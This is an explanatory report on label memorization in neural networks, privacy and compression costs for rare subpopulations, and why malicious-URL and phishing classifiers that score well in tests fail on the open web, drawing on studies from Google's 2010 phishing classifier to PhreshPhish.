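*Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists several definitions of memorization, including one for language models that can reproduce a string of text from their training data. Label memorization is narrower. It requires the classifier to give the right answer for an example, but not to store a copy of it.

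### Testing the idea on images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested whether networks memorize rare examples and whether this helps them with similar images. Measuring memorization directly would take millions of training runs, because it would mean removing each training image and retraining many times. They instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the training images. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 had trained on any given image and the other 1,200 had not. Comparing the two groups gave a memorization score for every training image and its influence on every test image, meaning how much including the training image changed the probability that a network labels the test image correctly.

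Feldman and Zhang used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs). On ImageNet, about 32% of training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of images at random. Feldman and Zhang found that the highly memorized images were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

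The theory also predicts that many test images each depend on one training image. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images affected | Share of test set | Test images that depended on only one training image |
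|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

They then removed every training image in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most about 2% of the training set, and trained 100 new networks. Accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38% on the 888 affected test images and from 76.06% to 73.52% on the whole test set. The 888 images accounted for nearly all of the overall loss. The removed images had therefore helped with a few closely related test images and hardly at all with anything else, as the theory predicts for training images that are the only examples of their subpopulations.

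Some of the effect comes from how people assembled the datasets. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates. But more than 80% of the pairs had lower influence, and most of those were similar images from different sources. The results were fairly stable across runs and network designs. Two separate runs on CIFAR-100 found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each set appeared in the other.

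Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that needs much less computation. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal representation of each image, and retrained only the final layer on random subsets. With this method they found only 38 training images with memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most of the memorization had happened in the earlier layers, so a developer who deletes a page from the training data and retrains only the last layer may remove very little of its effect.

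### Does reducing memorization always hurt?

Experiments published by Arpit and colleagues in 2017 seemed to contradict the theory. Some forms of regularization, which discourages a model from becoming too complex, made networks worse at fitting random labels but hardly affected their test accuracy. Feldman replies that nearly all of those networks still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly while scoring at most 78% on test data, so they must have been memorizing many labels. Only two of the techniques prevented a near-perfect fit, and both reduced test accuracy along with the ability to fit random labels.

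In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tried to suppress memorization directly. They gave each training image an extra, random label and trained a small added output layer to predict it from the network's internal representation. The layer can succeed only if that representation contains details that identify individual images. On ImageNet, it eventually predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. They then penalised the main network whenever the layer succeeded, until the layer's accuracy fell to chance.

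On ImageNet, the right amount of this penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%, but on CIFAR-100, with a different network, even a small penalty lowered it. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorization helps when a dataset has too few examples of some parts of the distribution, and can do harm otherwise.

The ImageNet result counts against the claim that less memorization always means lower accuracy, but it doesn't refute Feldman's theorem. The extra layer measures whether a network keeps enough detail to identify an image, not whether the network needs to train on that image to label it correctly. On CIFAR-100, for example, after the random labels had become unpredictable, the network still fitted its real training labels as well as before. Feldman and Zhang's experiment also removed whole images, along with anything general the network could have learned from them,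 while the penalty left all the images in place. The two ImageNet results are therefore compatible.

The theory also has support outside image recognition. Usynin and colleagues report that later studies of text datasets also found many training examples with an unusually large effect on a few test examples. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of the features it has stored. If so, a singleton could help with inputs outside its own subpopulation, which Feldman's basic model does not allow for.

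### Why compression and privacy cost rare subpopulations most

Developers often limit how much a classifier can memorize, whether or not they mean to, by using regularization during training or compressing the finished classifier to fit on a phone. Storing the label of one unusual page uses some of the classifier's limited capacity and corrects one training error, while learning a pattern shared by 500 pages may correct 500. The classifier therefore tends to lose the singletons first.

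Differential privacy limits memorization through a mathematical guarantee that changing one person's data has little effect on the result of training. In the form that Feldman analyses, changing one training label can multiply the probability of any prediction by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

Suppose there are ten equally likely classes and the other examples reveal nothing about a singleton's label. Ignoring the small allowance, a classifier with this guarantee labels the singleton correctly with probability at most e^ε/10. For ε = 1, this is 27%. With two examples in the subpopulation, the limit rises to e^(2ε)/10, or 74%, and with three it exceeds 100% and no longer restricts the classifier. A privacy guarantee that prevents a classifier from learning most singletons may therefore have no effect on subpopulations with a few more examples.

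Feldman calculated the cost for ten classes under Zipf's law when no example may have a memorization score above 0.5:

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Extra error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

The first two rows could describe two groups in one dataset of 60,000 examples, such as pages in a widely used language and pages in a less common one. The groups are equally varied, but the smaller one loses more than twice as much accuracy because it has fewer examples of each kind. The third row shows that a group can also lose more accuracy because it is more varied, even with just as many examples.

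Feldman cites experiments that support this. Differential privacy lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that privacy reduced accuracy more for smaller groups, and Hooker and colleagues found that compressing models reduced accuracy unevenly. In both cases the errors increased most on unusual examples. Better training methods may close part of the gap, but Feldman argues that some of it is unavoidable when data has a long tail.

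He suggests applying weaker regularization or a looser privacy guarantee to the groups that lose the most accuracy. A looser guarantee puts members of those groups at greater privacy risk, so developers would have to decide whether the extra accuracy justifies it. Like stratified sampling, this approach helps only groups that someone has identified.

### Can a classifier label an unseen kind correctly?

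Feldman calculates the lowest achievable error by assuming that a classifier can only guess the labels of unseen subpopulations at random. The CIFAR-100 experiment suggests that this is too pessimistic for images. After Feldman and Zhang removed the most influential training images, the networks still labelled 45% of the affected test images correctly, compared with 1% for random guessing among 100 classes. If a classifier did equally well on the unseen 17% in the Zipf example, those inputs would add about 9 percentage points to its error rate instead of 15.

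The 45% figure is only a rough guide. Feldman and Zhang chose those test images because they depended heavily on particular training images, which may make unseen kinds look harder than they are on average, but some related images probably remained in the training set, which makes them look easier. The result is also weak evidence about web addresses, where a phishing page may imitate a bank's page so closely that knowing other banks' pages doesn't help.

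Developers can test the assumption on their own data. Removing a singleton from the training set turns it into an example of an unseen kind, and the simplest justification of the Good-Turing estimate uses the same idea. In the earlier example, 8,100 singletons among 90,000 training addresses meant that about 9% of future addresses would be of unseen kinds. If classifiers trained without those singletons mislabel 30% of them, about 2.7% of future addresses will be of unseen kinds and mislabelled. Training on random subsets, as Feldman and Zhang did, takes less computation than removing singletons one at a time, because each run leaves out many of them. However, the smaller training sets will make the estimated error somewhat too high. The error estimate also depends on the singletons having correct labels.

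### How confident are classifiers when they are wrong?

Most classifiers give a probability with each label, and low probabilities for unfamiliar inputs would be useful. In Feldman's hardest case with two classes, the correct probability for an unseen kind is 50%. But ordinary training doesn't reliably produce such probabilities, because the training data contains no examples of unseen kinds.

A classifier can be confidently wrong about a kind of input it has never seen. Suppose a simple URL classifier adds points for suspicious features and converts the total s into a probability of harm, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If a password form, security wording and an unfamiliar domain each add 2 points, a small bank's login page fits the general pattern of phishing, scores 6 and receives a 99.8% probability of being harmful. The calculation does not take into account whether the training set contained any small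 banks. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an undated blog post, describes a similar tendency in larger models, which often fall back on a simple general pattern when an input is not close to any memorized example.

Some evidence suggests that classifiers are less confident on unusual inputs. Feldman cites a study in which Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot ranked images in MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet by how typical they were. Rankings based on a model's confidence agreed well with rankings based on human judgement and on how easily a differentially private model could learn each image. But the study concerns unusual members of known datasets, not kinds of input that were missing from training. And even if confidence tracks typicality closely on average, a classifier can still make many confident mistakes.

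Developers can also use the singletons they leave out of training to compare the classifier's confidence with its accuracy. If the classifier is wrong about 30% of them but gives its chosen labels an average probability of 95%, its confidence is probably just as misleading on the 9% of future addresses that belong to unseen kinds.

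## Why do malicious-URL classifiers that pass their tests fail on the open web?

A test set measures how well a classifier does on more inputs from the same source as its training data. If developers collect addresses from spam messages and hold some back for testing, they find out how well the classifier handles addresses from spam. People also reach pages through search engines, private messages and links on other sites. Those addresses may be quite different, so a classifier that does very well in its test can still do badly in a browser.

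The evidence on this question is unusually good because several research groups have tested malicious-URL classifiers with excellent test results on addresses from elsewhere. A system that worked well is a useful starting point because its developers described in detail how they collected their data.

### How Google's phishing classifier worked

*Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages* (Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif, 2010) described the classifier that Google had used since November 2008 to maintain its phishing blacklist. Chrome, Firefox and Safari used this list to warn people about dangerous pages. The classifier received about five million addresses a day from spam in Gmail and about a thousand from user reports of suspected phishing.

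The system first checked whether the host in the address was a bare number instead of a name. It also counted the parts of the host name, because phishers often put a bank's name in front of a domain of their own. It turned every word in the address into a yes-or-no feature, such as whether the path contained "login". Finally, it looked up the page's PageRank, Google's measure of how well linked a page is, and what share of the email sent from the domain was not spam.

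A crawler then opened the page and recorded the networks and countries that hosted it. The system also recorded whether the page had a password field, how many links led to other sites and which words were unusually prominent. In a month, the system could produce more than a million distinct features, although each page had only a few of them.

Logistic regression, the kind of scoring in the earlier example of a small bank's login page, combined the features into a probability, and the system classified the page as phishing if that probability was above 50%. Whittaker and colleagues also tried a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It performed about as well, so the choice of learning algorithm mattered little here.

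Google retrained the classifier every day on roughly ten million addresses from the previous three months. Nobody could label that many by hand, so Google used its own blacklist, labeling pages on the list as phishing and all others as harmless. The classifier therefore learned partly from its own earlier decisions, and a mistake on the blacklist could become a training label and lead to more mistakes of the same kind. Staff checked user reports and complaints to break such loops, but they manually reviewed fewer than 1% of inputs.

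In a test on addresses from the first half of August 2009, up to a month after the training data ended, the classifier caught 91.9% of the phishing pages and flagged about 0.01% of the harmless ones. Whittaker and colleagues also cite an outside study by Sheng and colleagues, which found that the blacklist included 97% of the phishing pages examined within two hours of an attack. The classifier's performance did not collapse when Google deployed it, but Google had tested it on the same stream of spam and user reports that it had to classify in use, which few other developers can do.

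### How 446 million addresses became 9.4 million

Google received 446 million addresses between 16 April and 14 July 2009, and about 2% of them ended up in the dataset.

| Stage | Addresses |
|---|---|
| Received | 446.2 million |
| Dropped as invalid or as belonging to well-known safe sites | 226.6 million |
| Dropped to avoid fetching too many pages from one site | 202.7 million |
| Dropped because of errors, such as a host that did not exist | 3.6 million |
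| Remaining, with complete data | 13.2 million |
| Kept after a limit on addresses per domain | 9.4 million |
| Of these, phishing according to the blacklist | 103,684 |

The limit of 150 addresses per domain per week reduced the weight of large sites. This made the sample somewhat less proportional but improved its coverage of rare kinds of addresses, much as stratified sampling does, although the limit applied to domains rather than subpopulations.

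One phishing campaign got around the limit of 150 pages per domain per week by spreading identical pages across hundreds of domains. These pages came from a single template that imitated a bank's website, and they made up about 51,000 of the 103,684 phishing pages, or 49%. Whittaker and colleagues suspected that a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, was hosting them.

They point out that the campaign really was that widespread, so a proportional sample ought to contain many copies of it. But the copies still distort any general description of phishing. About 60% of the dataset's phishing addresses had more than three parts before the domain in their host names. All the template's addresses did, and without them the figure falls to about 22%.

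The campaign may also have inflated the classifier's measured recall. When Whittaker and colleagues tested models on held-out parts of the three-month dataset, the models missed 5,217 phishing pages, for a recall of 95%. If the models caught every copy of the template, all the misses were among the other roughly 52,700 phishing pages, and recall on those was about 90%.

Whittaker and colleagues say that their data are not a random subset of web pages. Every harmless page was in the dataset because its address had appeared in spam or someone had reported it, and they describe the pages that survived filtering as already quite suspect. The false positive rate of 0.01% applies to such pages and may be higher or lower for pages that people find through a search engine.

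### Which errors the designers guarded against

Google's staff compiled a whitelist of 2,778 sites, including citibank.com and cnn.com, and the system dropped addresses on these sites before classifying them. Sites qualified only if they had high traffic and did not host arbitrary content from users. A person reviewed any flagged page with a high PageRank before it went on the blacklist. The system also merged similar phishing addresses into broader patterns, but avoided patterns that would match a well-linked site, so a few phishing pages on a large hosting service did not cause browsers to block the whole service.

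These safeguards protect popular sites, which is reasonable because blocking a bank with millions of customers does more harm than blocking one with a few thousand. But a small regional bank would not be on the whitelist, and its login page would probably have too low a PageRank to trigger a manual review. If the classifier flagged the page, the bank would depend on someone reporting the mistake.

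Some of the features could also count against small harmless sites. In the dataset, 24,478 of the 34,910 addresses hosted in Mexico (70%) were phishing, compared with 1.6% of those hosted in the United States. The bank template probably contributed to the Mexican figure, because its pages were hosted in many places at once. Whittaker and colleagues don't report how much weight the classifier gave each country, but a credit union's site hosted in Mexico would share this feature with more phishing pages than harmless ones.

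Whittaker and colleagues took more care to test their classifier on new phishing campaigns. A campaign can produce thousands of nearly identical pages, and a random split would put some in the training set and others in the test set. The test would then measure how well the classifier recognised campaigns from its training data. To avoid this, they divided the three months of data into five blocks of almost three weeks, according to when each address first arrived. They trained five models, each on four of the blocks, and tested each model on the block left out. Since phishing attacks rarely lasted more than a few days, most campaigns fell entirely inside one block.

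Google released a new model only if it passed three checks. The five test results had to average above 90% for both recall and precision, the share of flagged pages that are phishing. The model tested on the most recent block also had to exceed 90% on both measures, as did the final model on the full training set.

Leaving whole periods out of training is similar to leaving out singletons, because it turns known campaigns into examples of unseen kinds. It works less well for harmless pages. A large shop's pages appear in every period, so a model tested on one period has usually trained on very similar pages from the other four.

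Public datasets are often not deduplicated. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) describes a URL classifier whose developers rejected one public dataset because 47.6% of its rows were exact duplicates. If researchers split such a dataset at random, many test addresses will also be in the training set, and a classifier that has only memorised them will appear to generalise.

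### What the error counts leave out

In the tests on the left-out blocks, the models flagged 2,479 harmless pages. On the August data, the final classifier flagged 166 harmless pages and missed 1,382 phishing pages. Whittaker and colleagues give these counts without describing the pages, although one person could have read the 166 flagged in August in a day or two. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper whether the errors were spread over all kinds of page or fell mostly on small banks and other rare groups.

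Wrong labels affected the measured precision and recall. For the August data, Whittaker and colleagues waited ten days before taking labels from the blacklist, which gave Google's staff time to correct it. Most of the corrections added phishing pages that had been missing from the list. Some apparent false positives were therefore correct detections, and some apparent true negatives were missed phishing pages. As a result, precision was higher than in the earlier tests (99.0%, up from 97.5%), and recall was lower (91.9%, down from 95.0%).

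If the classifier misses a phishing page and nobody reports it, the page keeps its "harmless" label and the miss counts as a correct answer. Measured recall therefore covers only known phishing pages. Unfamiliar kinds of phishing are probably the most likely to escape both the classifier and the people reporting pages, so true recall is probably lower than measured recall, especially in the tail.

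### What happens when the addresses come from somewhere else

In *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, a paper for the Black Hat security conference, Sanders and Saxe (2017) tested how much a URL classifier depends on the source of its data. They used three sources, the first of which was VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted addresses through many security companies' scanners. The second was an internal collection at Sophos, the security company where they worked. The third combined harmless addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with phishing addresses from PhishTank, where volunteers report and verify phishing.

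| Source | Training addresses | Harmful training addresses | Test addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 10 million | 400,000 | 29.0 million |
| Sophos | 10 million | 400,000 | 3.8 million |
| Common Crawl and PhishTank | 10 million | 17,893 | 18.1 million |

Nearly all the training addresses dated from January 2017, and the test addresses came from February and March. Sanders and Saxe trained the same neural network separately on each of the three sources and tested each version on all three. They measured how many harmful addresses each version caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They also measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful address higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (guessing gives 50%).

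The version trained on Sophos data was by far the best on Sophos addresses but did poorly on those from Common Crawl and VirusTotal. The version trained on Common Crawl and PhishTank also transferred badly. Sanders and Saxe had expected this, because its training data had few harmful examples and all were phishing pages. The VirusTotal version transferred much better than the other two. One explanation they offer is that harmless addresses on VirusTotal tend to look more suspicious than most, so the network had to learn finer distinctions.

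They also trained a version on a random third of each training set. On all three test sets, it came close to the best single-source version or beat it. Its training set had ten million addresses, no more than the others, so the improvement came from variety, not quantity. The result does not show how this version would do on a fourth source, since it had trained on addresses from all three test sources.

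The VirusTotal version had an unusually low AUC on VirusTotal's own test addresses because the scanners had changed their verdict on one popular domain with many addresses, not because of unseen kinds. As with Google's bank template, a single domain had a large effect on a result meant to describe millions of addresses.

Tsai, Liow and colleagues (2024) found even larger drops and investigated their cause in *Toward More Generalized Malicious URL Detection Models*. They trained three neural networks on 56,754 addresses from a public dataset. AUC was between 97.8% and 99.9% on held-out addresses from the same dataset, but between 63.5% and 69.1% on 132,894 addresses from VirusTotal's daily queries. AUC also fell within a single source, from about 98% to between 61.6% and 69.3%, when they trained the networks on VirusTotal addresses from 2013 to 2017 and tested them on addresses from 2018 and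 2019.

Tsai and colleagues then examined which parts of an address most influenced one of the networks. The words "facebook" and "apple" counted strongly towards a harmful label, because phishing addresses often contain these names and very few harmless addresses in the training data did. The harmless examples in such datasets are often addresses that someone submitted as suspicious and that turned out to be safe, and hardly anyone submits the real Facebook. As a result, Facebook's own pages, which are among the most common on the web, are outliers for a classifier trained on this data.

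The code "E7" also counted as a sign of harm. Web addresses use codes like this to represent characters outside the Latin alphabet, and the codes for many Chinese characters begin with E7. A classifier that treats E7 as a sign of harm would give many harmless Chinese-language pages too high a score.

Rare words make such mistakes hard to avoid. A word that appears only once in the training set appears in only one class, so it looks like a perfect predictor of that class. Tsai and colleagues found that web addresses contain far more words tied to a single class than film reviews do. The words most strongly tied to one class also changed almost completely from one period to the next, so memorizing them helped little with later addresses.

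Kinds of address missing from the training set only partly explain the failure. Tsai and colleagues also tried a training method that removes information about how often each word occurs in each class, and they report that it raised AUC from the 60s to the 90s on real queries. The training addresses must therefore have contained much of what the networks needed, but ordinary training had taught the networks to rely on the wrong signs.

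Some newer models also transfer better. In *URL2Graph++* (2025), a model trained on one public dataset and tested on another reached an AUC of 96%, a precision of 92% and a recall of 88%. Two of the rival models lost considerable accuracy in the same tests. This is encouraging, but a model may transfer more easily between two public datasets than from a dataset to live traffic. *Role-Aware Multi-modal federated learning system for detecting phishing webpages* (2025) notes that the great majority of phishing research uses similar sources.

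### Where sampling bias comes from

Thirumuruganathan, Deniz and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Sampling Bias in Cybersecurity with Unlabeled Data*, argue that much of the mismatch between a classifier's training data and the data it meets in use is present on the first day of deployment. They call any such mismatch "sampling bias" and borrow three categories of error from survey research. Security researchers, however, often attribute a classifier's decline to attackers changing their methods over time.

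A coverage error occurs when the developers' source leaves out part of the population. Millions of addresses exist only inside company networks and never reach a public service such as VirusTotal. A sampling error occurs when developers choose unevenly from their source, for example by taking many ".edu" and ".gov" addresses because they are easy to label. A non-response error occurs when developers discard some of what they collected.

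Researchers often discard data because scanners disagree. They may label an address harmful if at least ten scanners on VirusTotal flag it, label it harmless if none do, and drop the rest. Sanders and Saxe dropped addresses that one to four scanners had flagged. This removes the doubtful addresses from both the training set and the test set. A deployed classifier has to label such addresses too, so it will probably perform worse than it did in testing.

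Thirumuruganathan and colleagues propose a check that requires no labels. Developers mix their training data with an equal number of inputs from recent use and train a simple classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier is right about half the time, the two sets are practically indistinguishable. In their experiments, the researchers treated accuracy of 60% or more as a sign of bias. The check is good at finding broad differences, but it would probably miss a kind of page that makes up one input in a thousand, because such pages hardly affect the classifier's overall accuracy.

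They also developed two methods that use unlabelled inputs to adapt a classifier to its new setting. Most of their experiments concern malicious programs. They report F-scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. A classifier that they trained and tested on the same collection of Windows programs had an F-score of 0.986. One trained on a different collection scored 0.725 on those programs, and the better method raised this to 0.938.

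The methods recovered less of the loss when the test contained programs unlike any in the training data or the unlabelled data. In one set of tests on Android apps, the better method recovered 12.4 of the 22.7 points lost when such programs were present, compared with 14.3 of 16.9 points on average. Unlabelled data can correct the proportions of the kinds of program that developers have already collected, but it is much less useful for kinds missing from both sets.

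### Why popular sites are poor examples of harmless ones

Harmful addresses are easy to obtain, because security companies and volunteers publish lists of them. Nobody publishes a comparable list of ordinary harmless addresses, so researchers often use the most popular sites instead. *Deep Dive*, from DNSFilter, a company that blocks dangerous domains, describes a review of about four dozen papers on detecting machine-generated domain names. All but two of the papers took their harmless examples from lists of popular sites.

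DNSFilter argues that lists of popular sites contain the wrong kind of harmless site. A deployed classifier is most useful for domains that have only just appeared, and popular sites differ from harmless new ones in language, domain ending and traffic. A classifier that uses the number of visitors as a feature can separate popular sites from new phishing sites without learning anything about phishing, but it will then tend to flag harmless new sites too. DNSFilter presents this as a conjecture, but in support it quotes a 2020 paper by Sivaguru and colleagues, which found that classifiers trained on Alexa, for many years the best-known list, produced many false positives on real traffic.

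The lists also contain domains, while lists of phishing pages contain full addresses. *Reliability and Robustness analysis of Machine Learning based Phishing URL Detectors* (2020) gives the example of Netflix, whose home page was on Alexa's list but whose Australian login page was not. The study's phishing addresses had long paths ending in particular files. A classifier trained on home pages and full phishing addresses can learn that long addresses are dangerous. To avoid this, the researchers collected addresses of inner pages by crawling 1,500 of Alexa's domains.

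Even where both classes include inner pages, the training data may lack the longest harmless addresses. In part of the training data described in *PHISHREV+* (2026), none of the 2,319 harmless addresses was longer than 161 characters, while the longest of the 457 phishing addresses had 415. Harmless addresses on the open web can easily exceed 161 characters, for example when an online shop adds search terms and tracking codes. These longer addresses would be outliers for a classifier trained on that data.

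According to *From Past to Present* (2025), a survey of malicious-URL detection, phishing datasets also concentrate on attacks against English speakers and users of common platforms, so they contain few attacks in other languages or on local services. Harmless examples taken from a popularity list can have a similar bias, because the list reflects the people whose visits the company that compiles it can measure.

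*Tranco* (Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues, 2018) compared four lists of popular sites and found that only about 70,000 of their combined 2.82 million or so sites appeared on all four. About half of Alexa's list of a million sites changed every day, and Alexa warned that ranks below 100,000 were not statistically meaningful. On another list, from Cisco, 28% of the entries could not be reached.

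Some popular sites were harmful. Google's blacklist contained 2,162 domains from a list published by the company Majestic, about 0.22% of Majestic's list. Le Pochat and colleagues found that Quad9, a service that blocks dangerous domains, exempted every domain on Majestic's list. They created Tranco, a combined list that changes much more slowly and is harder to manipulate. Many researchers now use Tranco in place of Alexa, which closed in 2023, but it still leaves out unpopular sites.

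Cleaning the data can make the problem worse. *Detecting Phishing Sites Using ChatGPT* (2023) took its harmless examples from Tranco's top 2,000 sites and removed 28 pornographic sites, 3 gambling sites and 9 illegal ones, because advertising on such sites might lead to phishing. Removing them makes the "harmless" label more reliable, but the test can no longer show whether a detector wrongly flags harmless gambling sites.

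*PhiShark2026* (2026) describes a better way to collect harmless pages. Its developers drew domains at random from a list of ten million. Because many phishing pages sit on free hosting services, they also collected harmless pages from those services in roughly the same proportions as the phishing pages, so a classifier trained on this data can't simply treat free hosting as a sign of phishing. But they removed every candidate for the harmless set that either of two existing detectors had flagged. This probably excluded some harmless pages that detectors tend to get wrong, which a new classifier would have benefited from seeing.

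Thirumuruganathan and colleagues isolated the effect of the harmless examples in one experiment. They took 100,000 domains from Tranco and another 100,000 at random from Crunchbase, a business directory, excluding any in Tranco's top million. They combined each set with the same harmful domains, trained a classifier on each combination, and tested it with the other set of harmless domains. Changing the harmless examples lowered the F-score by 5.3 points in one direction and 5.1 in the other.

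This is much less than the drop of about 30 points that Tsai and colleagues found, although the two studies used different measures. The classifiers in this experiment relied on hosting and registration records, which may transfer better than the characters in an address. The harmful examples also came from the same source throughout. Thirumuruganathan and colleagues recovered nearly all of the loss by using unlabelled domains.

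### How Chrome's built-in classifier did on new phishing sites

Chrome also runs phishing classifiers inside the browser to catch pages that are not yet on Google's blacklist. One examines a page's address and content. Another, which Google added later, compares the page's appearance with that of known phishing targets. If either score exceeds a threshold, Chrome shows a warning and reports the page to Google, whose servers decide whether to add it to the blacklist.

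These classifiers have much less information and time than the system Google described in 2010. They use only information available on the user's device, and Chrome stops extracting a page's features after half a second. Speed matters because opening one page can involve many addresses. *A New Dataset and Methodology for Malicious URL Classification* (2025) reports a median of 50 requests per page and concludes that a real-time classifier has about 10 milliseconds for each.

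In *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024) followed Chrome's system for more than three years. In May 2020, they visited 300 phishing sites from PhishTank, and Chrome never ran the classifier on 34% of them. In over a third of those cases, the model had failed to load, and in about a tenth, the page took too long to process. More representative training data would not have prevented any of these failures.

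The classifier also missed most of the sites it did examine. Pourmohamad and colleagues report a detection rate of 14%, but they attribute it both to the May 2020 sample and to the last of the six versions they tested. Elsewhere they say that the classifier missed 96% of sites in May 2020. By either figure, it missed at least 86%. They didn't measure false positives, so it is unclear how many sites it missed because it was set to avoid false warnings. Google changed the threshold several times during the study.

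In a second experiment, Pourmohamad and colleagues set up harmless imitations of phishing sites and visited them with Chrome, to find out whether its reports would get the sites onto the blacklist. They told Google about some of the sites and left others for Chrome to find. In May 2020, only one of 175 unreported sites was on the desktop blacklist after seven days. They informed Google of the problem and repeated the experiment in April 2023, with these results for unreported sites:

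| Kind of site | Sites | On the blacklist after seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Login page, visible to everyone | 105 | 57 |
| Login page, hidden from Google's crawlers | 70 | 4 |
| No login form on the first page | 70 | 0 |

Sites in the last row showed a login form only after visitors scanned a QR code or took some other step. Pourmohamad and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied too heavily on login forms. Pages without a password field already made up 13% of the phishing pages in Google's 2009 dataset.

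A gap in the training data could explain the result, but the failure may instead have occurred on Google's servers, which make the final decision about the blacklist. All 70 sites also came from a single phishing kit, a ready-made package for building such pages, so they are closer to one test of one subpopulation than to 70 separate tests.

### How many new addresses a deployed classifier receives

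Google's blacklist is now part of a service called Safe Browsing. *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome* (Google, 2024) reports that the service assesses more than 10 billion URLs and files every day, and that most unsafe sites exist for less than 10 minutes. Until 2024, Chrome's standard protection relied on a list that browsers updated every 30 to 60 minutes, so many sites disappeared before their addresses could reach users. Chrome now checks addresses with Google in real time, but a list can still contain only sites already identified as unsafe. Protection against other unsafe sites depends on how well a classifier handles an address that nobody has checked before.

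Common Crawl's archives give an idea of how quickly new addresses appear. *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) counts 2.16 billion pages, 668 million of them (31%) at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. In *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026), the figure was 479 million of 2.10 billion (23%). These percentages depend partly on the crawler's settings, because Common Crawl aims for a diverse archive each time and also revisits popular pages.

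Most new addresses probably belong to familiar kinds. A newspaper may publish hundreds of articles in a day, and a classifier can treat them all like the articles from the day before. So the share of inputs from unseen subpopulations must be well below the share of new addresses, but counting addresses can't show how far below.

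## Why do small error rates matter so much when harmful inputs are rare?

Nearly all the pages people open are harmless. A browser that wrongly blocks only one harmless page in a thousand may therefore show more false warnings than correct ones, even if it catches almost every phishing page. The share of its warnings that are correct depends on both how well the classifier works and how common phishing is.

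### How to calculate precision

Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, follows from the base rate r (the share of all inputs that are harmful), recall R (the share of harmful inputs flagged) and the false positive rate F (the share of harmless inputs flagged).

Recall and the false positive rate each describe one class, so neither changes if phishing becomes rarer but the kinds of page within each class stay the same. Precision does change, because it compares flagged pages from both classes.

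The probability that a random input is harmful and that the classifier flags it is R × r. The corresponding probability for harmless inputs is F × (1 − r). Precision is the first of these as a share of their sum:

precision = R × r / (R × r + F × (1 − r))

Suppose 1.1% of pages are phishing, about the same share as in the test data for Google's 2010 classifier. Suppose also that a classifier has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. Out of 100,000 pages, 1,100 are phishing, and the classifier catches 990 of them. It also flags 99 of the 98,900 harmless pages. So 990 of its 1,089 warnings are correct, a precision of about 91%.

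If only 0.05% of pages are phishing, the same classifier catches 45 of the 50 phishing pages and flags about 100 of the 99,950 harmless ones, so its precision is now 31%. If only one page in 10,000 were phishing, its precision would be 8%.

The formula is easier to use when written as odds, the number of harmful inputs for each harmless one:

odds among flagged inputs = r / (1 − r) × R / F

For this classifier, R/F is 900, so a flag multiplies the odds that a page is phishing by 900. Odds of 1 to 90 become 10 to 1, but odds of 1 to 2,000 remain less than even.

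A classifier with 90% recall needs a false positive rate of about a tenth of the base rate to reach 90% precision. If 0.05% of pages are phishing, it can flag only about one in every 20,000 harmless pages.

### How PhreshPhish tested classifiers on rarer phishing

Many phishing studies use test sets in which half the pages are phishing. In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) measured how precision changes when phishing is much rarer.

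The phishing addresses came from PhishTank, the Anti-Phishing Working Group and Netcraft, which gather reports of phishing. The harmless ones came from the anonymised browsing records of more than six million users of Webroot security software, and from searches for brands that phishers often imitate. Browsing records include the less popular pages that people open, which lists of popular sites leave out.

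Phishing pages soon disappear, and a crawler that arrives late may save a takedown notice and label it as phishing. To avoid this, Dalton and colleagues opened each address in a real browser within minutes of receiving the report. They automatically removed pages with titles such as "404 Not Found", then had a person inspect one page from each of the largest groups of similar pages and applied that person's decision to the pages most similar to it. When they cleaned two older public datasets the same way, they rejected 65.5% of the phishing pages in one and 43.8% in the other.

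Dalton and colleagues used the most recent 30% of pages in each class as the test set, so the classifiers could not learn from pages newer than the test pages. They then removed every test page that closely resembled a training page, such as one built from the same phishing kit.

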